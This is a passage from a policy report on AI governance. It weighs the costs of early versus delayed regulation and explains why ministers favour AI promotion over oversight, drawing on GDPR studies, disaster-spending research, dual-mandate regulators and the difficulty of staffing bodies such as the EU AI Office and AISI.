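### What early rules cost

Delay can be expensive, especially for poorer countries. The World Bank warns in its *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025* that late movers may lose export industries and fall further behind, though it adds that premature or poorly targeted investment would take money from other needs. Caution can also be deadly. Winter and Bullock argue that regulatory barriers to nuclear power have probably led to hundreds of thousands of early deaths from air pollution, because countries burned coal instead.

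The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is a more recent test. The EU passed this privacy law in April 2016 and began enforcing it on 25 May 2018, so researchers can compare the months before and after that date.

Jia, Jin and colleagues' *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (2025) uses records of start-up investments from 2014 to 2019 to compare how investment in European and American start-ups changed after May 2018. This method, called difference-in-differences, cancels out anything that affected both groups equally, such as a worldwide boom in venture capital. Relative to American start-ups, the number of monthly European deals led by US investors fell by about 21%, and the money in them by about 13%. Deals by EU investors also fell, but not by enough to rule out chance. The data cover 97,717 deals, and the estimated loss of American money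 is about $1.6 billion a year, according to *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025), a summary by the NBER, which published the paper. The pullback eased over time.

The method may exaggerate the effect. If some American investors moved their money from European start-ups to American ones, which are the comparison group, the measured difference counts that money twice. Two of the four authors also acknowledge support from the Data Catalyst Institute.

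*The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, an earlier study of venture investment, found much smaller effects in the two years between the law's passage and its enforcement than after enforcement began. Jia and colleagues think uncertainty caused part of the damage. No court had yet interpreted the GDPR's broad principles, and large platforms, whose arrangements small companies rely on, announced how they would comply only around the day the law took effect. Regulators with enough staff could probably have answered some of these questions beforehand, which would have reduced the damage.

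In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. When enforcement of the GDPR began, more than a third of the available apps left the store, and the rate at which new ones appeared fell by 47.2%. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations within a year of launch fell nearly as much as the number of launches, so the missing apps would not all have been failures. Using a market model, the researchers estimate that consumers will lose about a third of the benefit they get from apps in the long run. The remaining apps did intrude less on users' privacy, though part of that improvement had begun before the law.

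These figures are open to a serious objection. The GDPR applies to any developer in the world with users in the EU, so there were few unaffected apps to use as a comparison, and any other change in the store at that time could distort the result. A response from the University of Oxford (2022) points out that Google began a major purge of outdated apps in December 2017, while Apple's store had no similar drop in apps. The purge probably explains much of the exit, but not all of it. In a survey of 650 German developers by Janßen and colleagues, one in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided against launching an app they had already developed.

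Martin and von Grafenstein reviewed the economic research on the GDPR and think the law has, on balance, significantly harmed innovation in Europe. They also think it has had some positive effects and that some of the best-known papers have significant flaws.

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, disputes the larger claim that regulation explains why Europe has so few technology giants. *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (Bradford, 2024) attributes American success to more basic features of the country's legal and technological system, which the EU has not managed to reproduce. Some of the figures in Jia and colleagues' own paper support her. Since 2013, European venture funds have raised about $794 billion less than American ones, or roughly $70 billion a year. The estimated loss from the GDPR is about 2% of that. The comparison is crude, since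 one figure measures money that funds raised and the other measures American investment in Europe, but a privacy law seems unlikely to account for most of the gap.

Regulation still has costs, even if Bradford is right. A 21% fall in American-led deals matters to a start-up that cannot find an investor, whatever caused the wider gap. But all these estimates concern a binding law that thousands of companies had to obey. They cannot be used to estimate the cost of a public laboratory that tests models, or of twenty statisticians at an employment regulator.

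### The race between states

Politicians often describe AI as a race. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, US Vice President J. D. Vance told the EU that it was "late to the race" because its digital rules had held back progress, according to The Regulatory Review's *Do Digital Regulations Hinder Innovation?* (2025). He urged the EU to copy the American free-market approach. Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, made a related case in his 2024 report on European competitiveness, which called for "closing the innovation gap with the US and China" (quoted in Winter and Bullock). AI companies use the same argument when they lobby.

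A simple game with invented numbers shows when the argument works. Two countries each choose between promoting AI first and building oversight while promoting it. AI is worth 10 to each country if they advance at the same speed. Unchecked AI does 4 of damage at home. Oversight prevents the damage but reduces a country's payoff by 1. If only one country builds oversight, it slows down, and some of its benefit moves to its rival. The table gives the results when the rival's lead is worth 5 and when it is worth 1.

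| Choices | Lead worth 5 | Lead worth 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Both build oversight | 9 each | 9 each |
| One promotes first, the other builds oversight | Promoter 11, overseer 4 | Promoter 7, overseer 8 |
| Both promote first | 6 each | 6 each |

When the lead is worth 5, each country does better by promoting first, whatever the other does. It earns 11 instead of 9 if its rival builds oversight, and 6 instead of 4 if its rival also promotes first. The result is a prisoner's dilemma in which both countries promote first and earn 6 each, although each would have earned 9 if both had built oversight.

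When the lead is worth only 1, building oversight becomes the better choice whatever the rival does. A country that builds it earns 9 instead of 7 if the rival also builds oversight, and 8 instead of 6 if the rival promotes first. Promoting first is better only when the lead is worth more than the damage oversight prevents minus the cost of oversight, which here is 4 − 1 = 3.

So the race argument depends on how much ground a country loses by overseeing AI, and that depends on the kind of oversight. A country could lose a lot of ground by requiring a licence that holds up every new model for a year. Hiring testers, requiring companies to report accidents and asking for documents slow developers down very little, and for these the lead is probably closer to 1 than to 5. In one measurement, the share of model releases delayed or withheld was four percentage points higher in the EU than in Britain.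 Even if the AI Act caused the whole gap, European users lost little, and some of those releases were only late.

The argument is stronger when the race is for military advantage, since keeping up could be worth far more than 5 to a government that fears its rival. It is also stronger when damage crosses borders. Suppose half of the 4 units of damage falls on the other country. A government that counts only its own losses then has 2 units of damage to prevent instead of 4, and any lead worth more than 1 is enough to tempt it. Both countries still do better if both build oversight, so the race is also a reason for an agreement, a subject the United States and China took up in 2026. But each side would want to check that the other was keeping its word, and would need inspectors to do so.

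The game describes most countries poorly. Ghana is not competing with China to build the best model, and a country that buys AI from abroad is unlikely to give anyone a lead by adopting a few careful purchasing rules. A government may also misjudge the size of the lead. Two governments that both overestimate it will both promote first, even if the true figure is 1. According to Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Collingridge regarded competition between states as an obstacle to controlling technology, because rivals concentrate on improving the same technology and stop looking for alternatives.

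### Adoption makes later rules harder

The main argument against promoting first comes from the second half of Collingridge's dilemma. As a technology spreads, users, suppliers and budgets come to depend on it, a process he called entrenchment and economists call lock-in. An employer that adopts hiring software may cut its recruitment staff. The supplier gets a contract to protect, and the ministry that subsidised the software has a success to report. Parson explains why opponents are usually weaker. An innovation's benefits tend to be immediate and go to particular people, while its harms tend to come later and be spread thinly across many. Rejected applicants, for example, do not know who else was rejected.

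Collingridge thought large, inflexible technologies were the hardest to correct. According to Genus and Stirling, the warning signs he listed were long construction times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on special infrastructure. Data centres have all four of these features. He also described a "hedging circle" in energy planning, in which planners built power stations in case demand grew, and consumers then used more power because it was available. Governments that subsidise computing power in anticipation of demand could produce the same effect.

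Parson's historical evidence is mixed. In cases such as smog from car exhaust and damage to the ozone layer, scientists identified the harm only after industries were using the products on a large scale. Regulators gradually got these problems under control, but more slowly and with more conflict than when they had understood the harm from the start. Still, he finds that regulation usually catches up. Governments let millions of dirty cars onto the roads, for example, and then made manufacturers clean them up. Parson counts late regulation as a success only where the environment can recover from the damage done in the meantime. Most of his cases involve pollution and industrial safety, where inspectors can measure emissions, so they may make catching up look easier than it will be for software.

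The GDPR shows that a late law can change an established industry, but it also suggests that regulating late does extra damage. In Janßen and colleagues' model, the law reduces the number of apps in two ways. It discourages new apps by raising development costs and lowering revenue, as it would have done if passed ten years earlier. It also drives out existing apps whose owners would have to pay to rebuild them. An earlier law would have avoided much of this second loss, because developers would have built the apps to comply from the start. The loss of a third of the apps in Google's store, or whatever share of it Google's own purge does not explain, is therefore partly a result of regulating late, which people who cite the GDPR as a reason to delay AI rules seldom mention.

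AI adoption may be easier to reverse than the adoption of cars or power stations. The World Bank notes that users can easily switch providers. But switching is harder for a tax office that has redesigned its procedures around one system than for a firm that pays for a chatbot by the month. Switching also doesn't help a regulator much if every provider opposes the same rule. The Tony Blair Institute strongly supports adoption, but thinks poorer countries have an advantage because they can design safeguards before commercial interests become entrenched.

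Lock-in changes the calculation in the example of the product that might be harmful. Waiting two years with a good team cost 32, against 40 for acting at once, but this assumed that the rule would still cost 40 later. If adoption raises the cost of the rule above 56, acting at once becomes cheaper, however good the team is. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues that in some complex systems delay can cost orders of magnitude more than early action. A government that subsidises adoption while it waits raises the cost of acting later. It can slow this rise by buying from several suppliers, keeping contracts short and insisting on terms that let it take its data and leave.

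## Why does promotion reward ministries more than oversight?

A government that puts off binding rules can still hire testers and statisticians, but the large economies seldom did so before promoting AI. Part of the explanation is that subsidies soon give a minister something to announce, whereas good oversight prevents harm, and harm that did not happen is hard to publicize.

### Credit for what people can see

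In *Congress*, a 1974 book on how American legislators win re-election, the political scientist David Mayhew called credit claiming one of their main activities. A politician claims credit by leading people whose support matters to believe that he or she personally got the government to do something they want. This works best with what Mayhew calls a particularized benefit, such as a dam, which goes to a specific person, group or place and which the politician seems to have had a hand in awarding. A politician who says "I am responsible for passing a bill to curb inflation" will convince hardly anyone, because many others supported the bill and voters can't easily check who did what.

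Much AI promotion, like a dam, gives politicians a specific benefit to claim credit for. When a university gets cheap computing time or a city gets half-price software, the award has a date, a number and a grateful recipient. Ministers can also claim credit more easily than Mayhew's legislators, who each had to stand out among 535. In the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee transcript *Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology (non-inquiry session)* (2024), Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, describes his task as showing every citizen that investment in science and technology "can deliver real, meaningful change".

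It is less clear that voters notice. *Credit Claiming and Accountability for Legislative Effectiveness* (Simas, Kistner and colleagues, 2025) examined what members of Congress wrote on social media and in newsletters from 2009 to 2022. The members who claimed the most credit were also the most effective legislators, so the claims were generally honest. In experiments, people who read such claims thought better of the politician. But members who claimed more credit were no more popular with their real constituents, and the dataset was large enough to rule out even small gains. The likely reason is that only 1% to 5% of constituents follow their member online or subscribe to the newsletter.

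Simas and colleagues suggest that politicians may be writing for other people, such as interest groups, journalists and fellow politicians. Mayhew also noticed these small, expert audiences. In the 1960s the postal unions closely watched the committees that dealt with their members' pay, and gave money and volunteers to politicians who helped them. For AI, the equivalent audience is probably developers, firms hoping for subsidies, the business press and the prime minister who will choose the next cabinet. Most of them have more reason to notice a new data centre than the hiring of an inspector.

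### Blame for what goes wrong

Weaver (1986) argued in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* that politicians care more about avoiding blame for unpopular actions than about claiming credit for popular ones. He attributed this to voters' negativity bias, which makes them more sensitive to losses than to gains.

Ministers get less credit for overseeing AI than for promoting it, because a regulator's mistakes are public and its successes are mostly invisible. Suppose a minister sets up a regulator for software that ranks job applicants. If the regulator stops a biased tool, some women get interviews they would otherwise have missed, but they never find out. If it lets a biased tool through, newspapers ask why the minister's regulator failed, and if it blocks a sound one, the vendor complains about red tape. A minister who only subsidised the tool can report how many firms adopted it, and can blame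 the vendor if it turns out to be biased.

Fear of blame can also push a minister towards oversight, once there are victims people can see. In February 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, gave evidence for the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026). He had not seen a review of the gaps in AI regulation as a whole. He could name one gap, which was that some chatbots fell outside the Online Safety Act, and the government was seeking powers to close it. He said the testimony of bereaved parents was one reason for moving fast, though their cases concerned online harm in general and not chatbots. Rejected job applicants seldom know enough to give such testimony.

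Weaver lists passing the buck as one strategy for avoiding blame, and an independent regulator gives a minister someone to blame when something goes wrong. His theory therefore gives a minister a reason to create a regulator as well as reasons not to. It may also overstate how much more strongly voters react to losses than to gains. When governments reform welfare, voters seem to reward them for expanding benefits about as much as they punish them for cuts.

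### What voters rewarded after disasters

The best-known test of these incentives is *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009), which examines whether American voters reward the president's party for spending on disaster relief, disaster preparedness, or both.

The data cover nearly every US county over the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They include each county's vote, the damage from events such as floods, storms and earthquakes, and the federal money spent there. The spending is divided into relief, such as payments to farmers for lost crops and grants for clearing debris, and preparedness, such as flood defences, training for firefighters and planning for hurricanes. From 1985 to 2004 disasters caused about $16.5 billion of damage a year. The federal government spent about $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness, a ratio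 of nearly 16 to 1.

Healy and Malhotra compared each county with itself at different elections, because comparing one county with another would be misleading. A farming county, for example, might receive a lot of crop relief and also vote Republican for other reasons. Healy and Malhotra also controlled for the national swing in each year, disaster damage and the county's previous vote. This let them test whether the president's party did better than usual in a county that had received more money than usual in the three years before the election.

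Raising disaster relief from $1 to $10 per person won the president's party about 0.77 percentage points in the county, or one extra vote for roughly every $27,000 spent. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect. Voters did not reward even preparedness projects that began and finished within one presidential term, so they were probably not confused about which president to thank.

Voters rewarded relief paid directly to individuals, such as the farmers' payments, but not relief that served everybody, such as clearing debris. Presidents' spending was consistent with this. Counties that had supported the president's party got more relief, but not more preparedness spending. Relief per person rose from $5.00 in the three years before the 1988 election to $68.18 before the 2004 election, while preparedness spending, excluding firefighting grants, fell from $1.41 to $0.53.

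Healy and Malhotra then estimated how much voters were losing. A 1% increase in preparedness spending over two election cycles reduced damage in the next cycle by about 0.105%. Damage averaged $47 billion per cycle, so the saving was about $49 million. The 1% increase cost $6.7 million, so each dollar prevented about $7.37 of damage in a single cycle. A levee lasts longer than one cycle, but it wears out, and money saved later is worth less than money saved now. With 6% wear and 4% interest a year, the value of the savings falls by about a third every four years, and all future savings add up to about $15 per dollar spent.

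The statistical uncertainty in the 0.105 alone means that figure could be anywhere from about $3 to about $27. It is also an average, and Healy and Malhotra acknowledge that an extra dollar would probably do less, because governments tend to pursue the most urgent projects first.

### Do voters dislike prevention, or fail to see it?

Healy and Malhotra concluded that voters "seem interested only in the cure". Gilens, Mendelberg and Short disagree in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (2024). They surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023. In the first survey, 69% wanted the government to put prevention ahead of relief and 20% wanted the opposite. They also described an imaginary governor running for re-election who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to spend more on disasters. Spending more on prevention helped the governor 3.3 times as much as spending more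 on relief.

People may be more public-spirited in surveys than in the voting booth, so Gilens and colleagues also looked at votes. Between 1990 and 2022, state legislatures put 11 measures devoted to disaster preparedness to voters at general elections. Voters approved 82% of them, compared with 75% of all such referendums over a similar period.

These results can be reconciled with the election data. Everyone in the survey knew what the governor had spent, and everyone at a referendum reads the question, but few people in an ordinary election know how much their county received for flood defences. Simas and colleagues similarly found that credit claiming works in experiments, but that hardly anyone hears the claim in real life. Healy and Malhotra's finding that voters did not respond to even the largest preparedness projects counts against this explanation. But a large project can still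 get little publicity, and they had no measure of news coverage.

Politicians may also misjudge the public. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, which summarises research on state legislators, reports that legislators typically think the public cares more about disaster relief than preparedness. Legislators who believe this have little reason to publicise preparedness, so voters still don't hear about it.

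### How far this carries over to AI

The $15 estimate does not carry over to AI. Healy and Malhotra could calculate it because disasters are frequent and their damage is recorded in dollars, whereas nobody keeps a comparable account of the harm AI does. In 95% of the study's county records, at least one event had caused $50,000 or more in damage in the three years before the election.

The comparison between relief and preparedness also differs from the one between promoting AI and overseeing it, because relief comes after harm and AI promotion comes before it. The study supports one half of the argument, that spending to prevent harm earns a government few votes, but it does not show that promoting AI earns many. Voters rewarded payments to individuals, while most AI subsidies go to companies and researchers, who are a tiny share of the electorate. Any reward for promoting AI probably comes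 from the small, expert audiences that Mayhew described.

Oversight might become popular after a disaster. After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, Californians approved a $4.1 billion flood-control bond by 64% to 36%, though most of the money was for an area far from the big cities whose residents backed it. But in New Orleans itself, interest faded quickly. In late 2006, 30% of residents put repairing the levees and pumps among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% named hurricane protection as their main concern. The two questions differed somewhat, but the fall is too large for wording alone to explain.

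Governments can also publicise prevention deliberately. In the late 1990s a federal programme called Project Impact gave 57 communities between $500,000 and $1 million each to prepare for disasters, and worked with local businesses and leaders. From 1996 to 2000 the Democrats, who held the presidency, gained 1.9 percentage points more in the counties with these communities than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra call this only suggestive, since the chosen communities may have differed in other ways.

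An AI testing body would find this harder to copy, because its most newsworthy findings are often bad news. At the February 2026 hearing Chi Onwurah, who chairs a parliamentary committee on science and technology, raised a report that AISI had published two months earlier, in which testers got past the safeguards of every system they tried. The work was useful, but the minister was left to explain the result and could not claim it as a success.

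### What members of North Carolina's AI council said

All this evidence relies on inferring motives from votes and spending. For *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026), Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues instead interviewed nine members of the AI Leadership Council, which advises North Carolina's government. They interviewed five before the state published its AI roadmap in July 2026 and four afterwards. They also read 49 policy documents from 19 states and recorded which provisions had legal force.

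The study covers the state's own AI systems, so it compares two kinds of oversight, not oversight with promotion. The first kind lets the government see which AI systems it is running. Agencies already had to keep lists of these systems, and an executive order already required cabinet agencies to set up oversight teams. The second kind lets members of the public object. State policy tells agencies to notify people who may be affected when they use AI in a decision about benefits, but by its own terms the policy creates no enforceable right. A feedback channel and a duty to disclose AI use in benefits decisions were still only recommendations, due in December 2026 and March 2027. People could still appeal benefits decisions in the ordinary way, but an appeal is of limited use to someone who does not know that AI played a part.

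Gaikwad and colleagues found four reasons behind the roadmap. Members thought AI was coming whether people liked it or not. They wanted to be early, and one said that "the first states to organize are the ones who are going to win". They also thought the technology was changing too fast for a ten-year plan, and they wanted the public's trust before going further. These reasons favoured measures that the governor's side could adopt quickly and that the public could see. They fitted less well with a right to complain, which needs careful definitions and a new law and helps mainly after something has gone wrong. This is close to what the theory of credit claiming predicts.

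But members also gave more ordinary reasons. An executive order can create a list of systems, while most enforceable rights require legislation, and two bills with enforcement powers had not moved since 2025. Staff were also short, and one member said the timing of some commitments depended on staffing, to avoid overloading the people responsible for them. If the legislature never passes the law and the agency cannot staff a complaints desk, the roadmap would look the same even if nobody were seeking credit.

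Gaikwad and colleagues do not claim that officials meant to substitute trust for protection. They interviewed nine people, with different people before and after publication, and an interviewee who wanted credit would be unlikely to admit it. They propose watching whether politicians start citing the published lists as a reason to wait for stronger measures, which would mean that the visible part of oversight is delaying the rest.

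The strongest AI law that North Carolina had enacted also fits the pattern seen with disasters. It makes it a serious crime to use AI to create sexual images of identifiable children. The offence has an obvious culprit and victim, which a mistaken benefits decision often lacks.

### Who holds the AI portfolio

Ministers feel these incentives most strongly when they are responsible for both promotion and oversight, because the two then compete for the same person's time and budget. The table shows how five governments have assigned these responsibilities.

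| Government | Main home of AI promotion | Main home of AI testing or enforcement | Same political head? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Technology ministry until July 2026; several departments since | AISI, in the same ministry until July 2026; existing regulators | Yes, for AISI, until July 2026 |
| US | White House and Commerce Department | CAISSI, in the Commerce Department; agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission | Yes for testing, no for much enforcement |
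| EU | Commission department for digital policy | AI Office, in the same department; national authorities | Yes, for general-purpose models |
| Japan | Headquarters led by the prime minister; economy ministry | Testing institute in an agency under the economy ministry | Partly |
| India | Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology | The same ministry, through voluntary guidelines | Yes |

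The EU combines promotion and oversight most closely. Its AI Office enforces the rules on general-purpose models, but the Commission also gave it the job of supporting AI innovation, so the two aims conflict within a single office. In the United States, the Commerce Department houses both the AI export programme that President Trump ordered in 2025 and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

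Britain's old arrangement was just as close. In February 2026, the Minister for AI Opportunities answered to Parliament for AISI. The Joint Committee on Human Rights asked him about AISI's legal status, a scheme to test products with some rules relaxed, and the Sovereign AI Unit, which invests in British AI companies. He called the balance between building AI at home and buying it abroad "the most important question that I think about" on the country's AI future. AI in public services was another minister's responsibility, and when Onwurah asked what powers existed to enforce standards across government, he offered to write to her.

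In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished the technology ministry. Kanishka Narayan kept the AI brief and became the first AI minister to attend cabinet, according to *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK's first cabinet-level AI minister* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) described responsibility for technology policy as scattered across government. Within days, members of the House of Lords asked ministers to clarify the strategy and funding for AI and science, according to *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans* (Saran, 2026). Splitting up a ministry does not necessarily separate promotion from oversight, and it can leave nobody clearly in charge of either. That may be why Burnham decided to chair a cabinet committee on AI himself.

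### One body with two duties

A public body has a dual mandate when it must both promote an industry and regulate it. Governments have split these roles in several industries, usually after a disaster. Three cases show how much the split changed.

In 1954, Congress asked the US Atomic Energy Commission both to encourage civilian nuclear power and to keep it safe. The commission licensed reactors while paying for research to develop them. In hearings that began in 1972, some of its own experts doubted that the emergency cooling systems would work, and critics accused the agency of putting the industry's growth first. Congress abolished the commission in 1974, giving responsibility for safety to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and research and development to a different agency.

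In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission led by John Kemeny found that the new regulator, which had inherited many of its people and rules from the old agency, still had some of that agency's promotional outlook. The commission also found that the regulator was so preoccupied with licensing plants that it had neglected wider safety questions, and that its organisation, staff and attitudes left it unable to guarantee an acceptable level of safety. More inspectors and better operator training followed the accident, so the 1974 split seems to have achieved little by itself.

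The Minerals Management Service, part of the US Interior Department, leased the seabed to oil companies, collected the royalties and inspected the rigs. In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers and causing the largest marine oil spill in American history. A national commission reported in January 2011 that the pursuit of revenue had taken priority over safety. Former directors said that royalties had taken up most of their time. The agency also had too few trained inspectors, and its resources had not kept pace as companies drilled in deeper water.

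The government divided the agency into three, with separate offices for revenue, leasing and safety, but all three stayed in the Interior Department. The split removed the competing duty without giving the safety office the capacity it lacked. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the safety bureau's reorganisation had still not fixed long-standing weaknesses in its investigations and enforcement.

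Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency was part of the economy ministry, which also promoted nuclear power. After the Fukushima disaster of March 2011, an independent commission appointed by parliament blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, TEPCO, and called the regulators' independence a mockery. The regulators and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a large tsunami could cut off all power at the site, but the regulators had not made the company act.

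Japan replaced the agency in September 2012 with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, outside the economy ministry. New rules restricted its staff from returning to ministries that promote nuclear power. It applied stricter standards to existing plants, and the first reactor did not restart under them until August 2015. In November 2024 it formally rejected a restart for the first time, because it could not rule out an active fault beneath a reactor at Tsuruga. The separation was imperfect, and in 2022 the authority admitted that its officials had held undisclosed meetings with energy officials about letting reactors run longer. Still, this is the clearest improvement of the three cases, and the one in which separation came with new powers, stricter rules and limits on where staff could go next.

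These cases have two weaknesses as evidence against dual mandates. All three are famous because something went wrong, and dual mandates that work don't prompt inquiries. In the two reforms that followed disasters, public anger and fear within the industry would probably have produced some of the later improvement even without separation.

### The case for one ministry

Keeping promotion and oversight together has advantages. The people who fund an industry learn how it works, and the companies they fund have reasons to talk to them. A testing team inside a powerful ministry can find out about a subsidy while officials are still designing it and ask for safety conditions, whereas a small separate regulator may learn of it only once it is public. Narayan made a version of this argument for AISI. He told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that no other institute in the world had such access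 to models before release, and that he saw no reason to change its design. He also said its staff shared what they learned with Ofcom, the communications regulator.

But that access depends on the developers' consent, and a ministry that also wants their investment has reasons not to upset them. AISI's findings would be more valuable to the public if a minister could not delay or soften them.

Separate regulators have their own bias. A body that answers only for safety gets blamed for every accident but no credit for the useful products it allows, so Weaver's theory predicts that it will refuse too much. Critics have said for years that nuclear regulation in the United States is too restrictive. In 2024, fifty years after splitting the old agency, Congress moved partway back toward combining promotion with oversight. It told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to revise its mission statement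 so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear power.

Some arrangements fall between the two extremes. The Deepwater Horizon commission recommended that the safety agency stay within the Interior Department but have a director with a fixed term, so that a minister could not easily remove one who caused trouble. An AI testing body could have the same protection, along with its own budget and the right to publish without a minister's approval. In Britain, a proposal for a regulator separate from AISI would go further. A government can also easily drift the other way. Japan's testing institute sits in an agency under the economy ministry, which also housed the nuclear regulator before Fukushima, although the institute only tests AI and does not issue licences.

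## Can governments hire people who understand AI?

A government that decides to oversee AI has to find people who can do the work, and many of them work for the companies that need overseeing. The EU has struggled to hire them even with a law in place. The AI Act gave the AI Office well over 100 responsibilities, but in autumn 2025, more than a year after its launch, the office still had no head for its safety unit.

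### How big the pay gap is

At that time the AI Office was advertising jobs at salaries between $55,000 and $120,000, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. Technical staff at the leading AI companies could easily earn seven-figure packages, and a few earned hundreds of millions. Even a $1 million package is more than eight times the top of the office's range and 18 times the bottom.

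EU officials pay very little tax, which narrows the pay gap but does not close it. Even if an official paid no tax and an engineer lost half of a $1 million package to tax, the engineer would take home $500,000, more than four times the best-paid official's $120,000. But part of such a package is usually shares, which can lose their value, and a public job is more secure. Some people also prefer public service, and the office has hired good researchers at these salaries.

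Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, told Transformer that the salaries would count as good in almost any other sector. The difficulty is therefore limited to one small labour market, and it varies with the job. Checking whether hiring software favours men requires a good statistician, and few statisticians have to turn down a million dollars to join a regulator. The pay gap is widest for the oversight of frontier AI, because an official who tests whether a new model can break into a bank's network needs skills that the model's developer also wants to hire.

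Rich governments could afford to close much of the pay gap. Forty specialists at $1 million each would cost $40 million a year, about 0.7% of what US agencies awarded in AI grants and contracts in 2024. Pay rules are more often the obstacle. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, told Transformer that rigid pay scales leave the European Commission little room to attract people from the private sector.

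High salaries are also politically difficult. A tester on $1 million would earn several times as much as the minister, and a newspaper could easily make a story out of that. A minister who fears blame would rather leave the post empty, since few voters would notice.

### Slow hiring, nationality and security checks

Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Transformer that recruitment to the AI Office takes several months and that some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. The institute campaigns for strong enforcement of the AI Act and gives money to Transformer's publisher, so it is not a neutral source. But the search for a lead scientific adviser, who would evaluate general-purpose models, supports his account. Applications closed in December 2024, and about nine months later the office had still not hired anyone.

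Only EU citizens can work for the Commission. This excludes American, Indian and Chinese researchers who already live in Paris or Amsterdam, and since Brexit it has excluded the British. The Commission also faces informal pressure to balance the EU's 27 nationalities among its staff. Baneth doubted a fixed quota existed, but thought politicians wanted a staff with varied backgrounds. Siddhi Pal of Interface, a European think tank, said the office would struggle to hire even if it could create more posts, because few AI experts have European nationality and many of those move to the United States or to cities with more AI companies than Brussels.

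Nationality rules have a purpose, because the AI Office can fine foreign companies and ask for their secrets, and governments may trust its decisions more if its officials come from across the EU. The rule makes little difference when the Commission hires lawyers, because the EU has plenty of them. It is a much bigger obstacle when only a few thousand people in the world have the right experience and most of them are not EU citizens.

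Security checks add to the delay. A government tester may see a model months before its release, or try to get it to explain how to make a weapon, so the government has to vet the tester first. These checks are slower for people who have lived in several countries, as many AI researchers have. Accepting foreigners widens the choice of candidates but does not necessarily speed up hiring, because the government still has to vet them.

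### When the experts come from the companies

Hiring from the AI industry brings in knowledge but also conflicts of interest. Von Knebel writes in *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, a policy brief for the Canadian research institute Mila, that the companies governments want to regulate employ nearly all the people with the necessary expertise. He warns of regulatory capture, in which policy comes to serve an industry instead of the public. An official who hopes for a job at an AI company has a reason to go easy on it. Capture can also happen without any hope of gain, when officials see a company's engineers as colleagues and trust what they say, or when the company is their only source of information.

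Both European bodies have hired from the industry. The AI Office's safety unit recruited Simon Möller from Google, though its first member, Jan Brauner, came from the University of Oxford and the research organisation RAND. AISI hired Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI, who by autumn 2025 was also advising the prime minister. There is no sign that any of them favoured a former employer, and they know things about training models that outsiders could not easily learn.

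A simple safeguard is to keep new officials away from cases involving their last employer. This works in banking, where a supervisor who has worked for one bank can inspect dozens of others. It works less well in AI because only a handful of companies make frontier models. If the only official who knows how Google trains its models cannot work on Google, the office loses much of the benefit of hiring that person.

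Research on officials who leave for industry is mixed. Von Knebel cites studies in which companies preferred to hire regulators who had been tougher than average, perhaps because toughness is a sign of competence. The prospect of a good job later can also give officials a reason to learn the subject well. But other research found that commissioners who later worked in industry became more supportive of it during their last year in office.

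Some governments therefore ban officials from joining the industry for a period after they leave. The pay gap makes these bans unusually costly for officials who work on AI. An official who could leave a $120,000 job for one paying $1 million gives up as much as $880,000 for each year of the ban, and a candidate who knows this may never apply. A government could pay people during the ban, as some banks and investment funds do for departing staff, but a minister would have to defend that expense too.

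### Three bodies compared

The table compares the main public bodies that examine frontier AI in the EU, Britain and the United States. The latest staff figures for AISI are from August 2025, and CAISI's size is known only roughly.

| | AI Office (EU) | AISI (UK) | CAISSI (US) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founded | 2024 | 2023 | 2023, as the US AI Safety Institute |
| All staff | More than 125 (autumn 2025) | About 250 (August 2025) | Very few |
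| Staff for frontier models | 36 in the evaluation unit (July 2026); about 40 in the safety unit (September 2026) | About 90 technical staff (August 2025) | Unknown |
| Money | €46.5m | £100m to start; about $80m a year by 2026 | $10m a year |
| Legal powers | Can demand documents and access to models, and fine companies | None | None |
| Known departures | At least two staff to AISI in 2025 | At least one specialist to the AI Office | Two directors in 2026 |

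The EU's figure of 125 people covered the whole AI Office, including many who did not work on frontier models. Three smaller figures probably describe roughly the same team. Stan put the evaluation unit at 36 people on 28 July 2026, and three days later the Associated Press reported that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies (ABC News, *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, 2026). Together these would make 74 people, but the New York Times counted only about 40 in the safety unit in late September, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026).

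On that reading, the EU had about 40 people working on the most capable models two months after its enforcement powers began, while Britain had more than twice as many technical staff a year earlier but no such powers. The comparison is rough, because some of AISI's technical staff may build tools or do basic research. Unlike AISI, the EU's team also has a deadline. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the team sent its first formal requests for information to developers on 24 August 2026.

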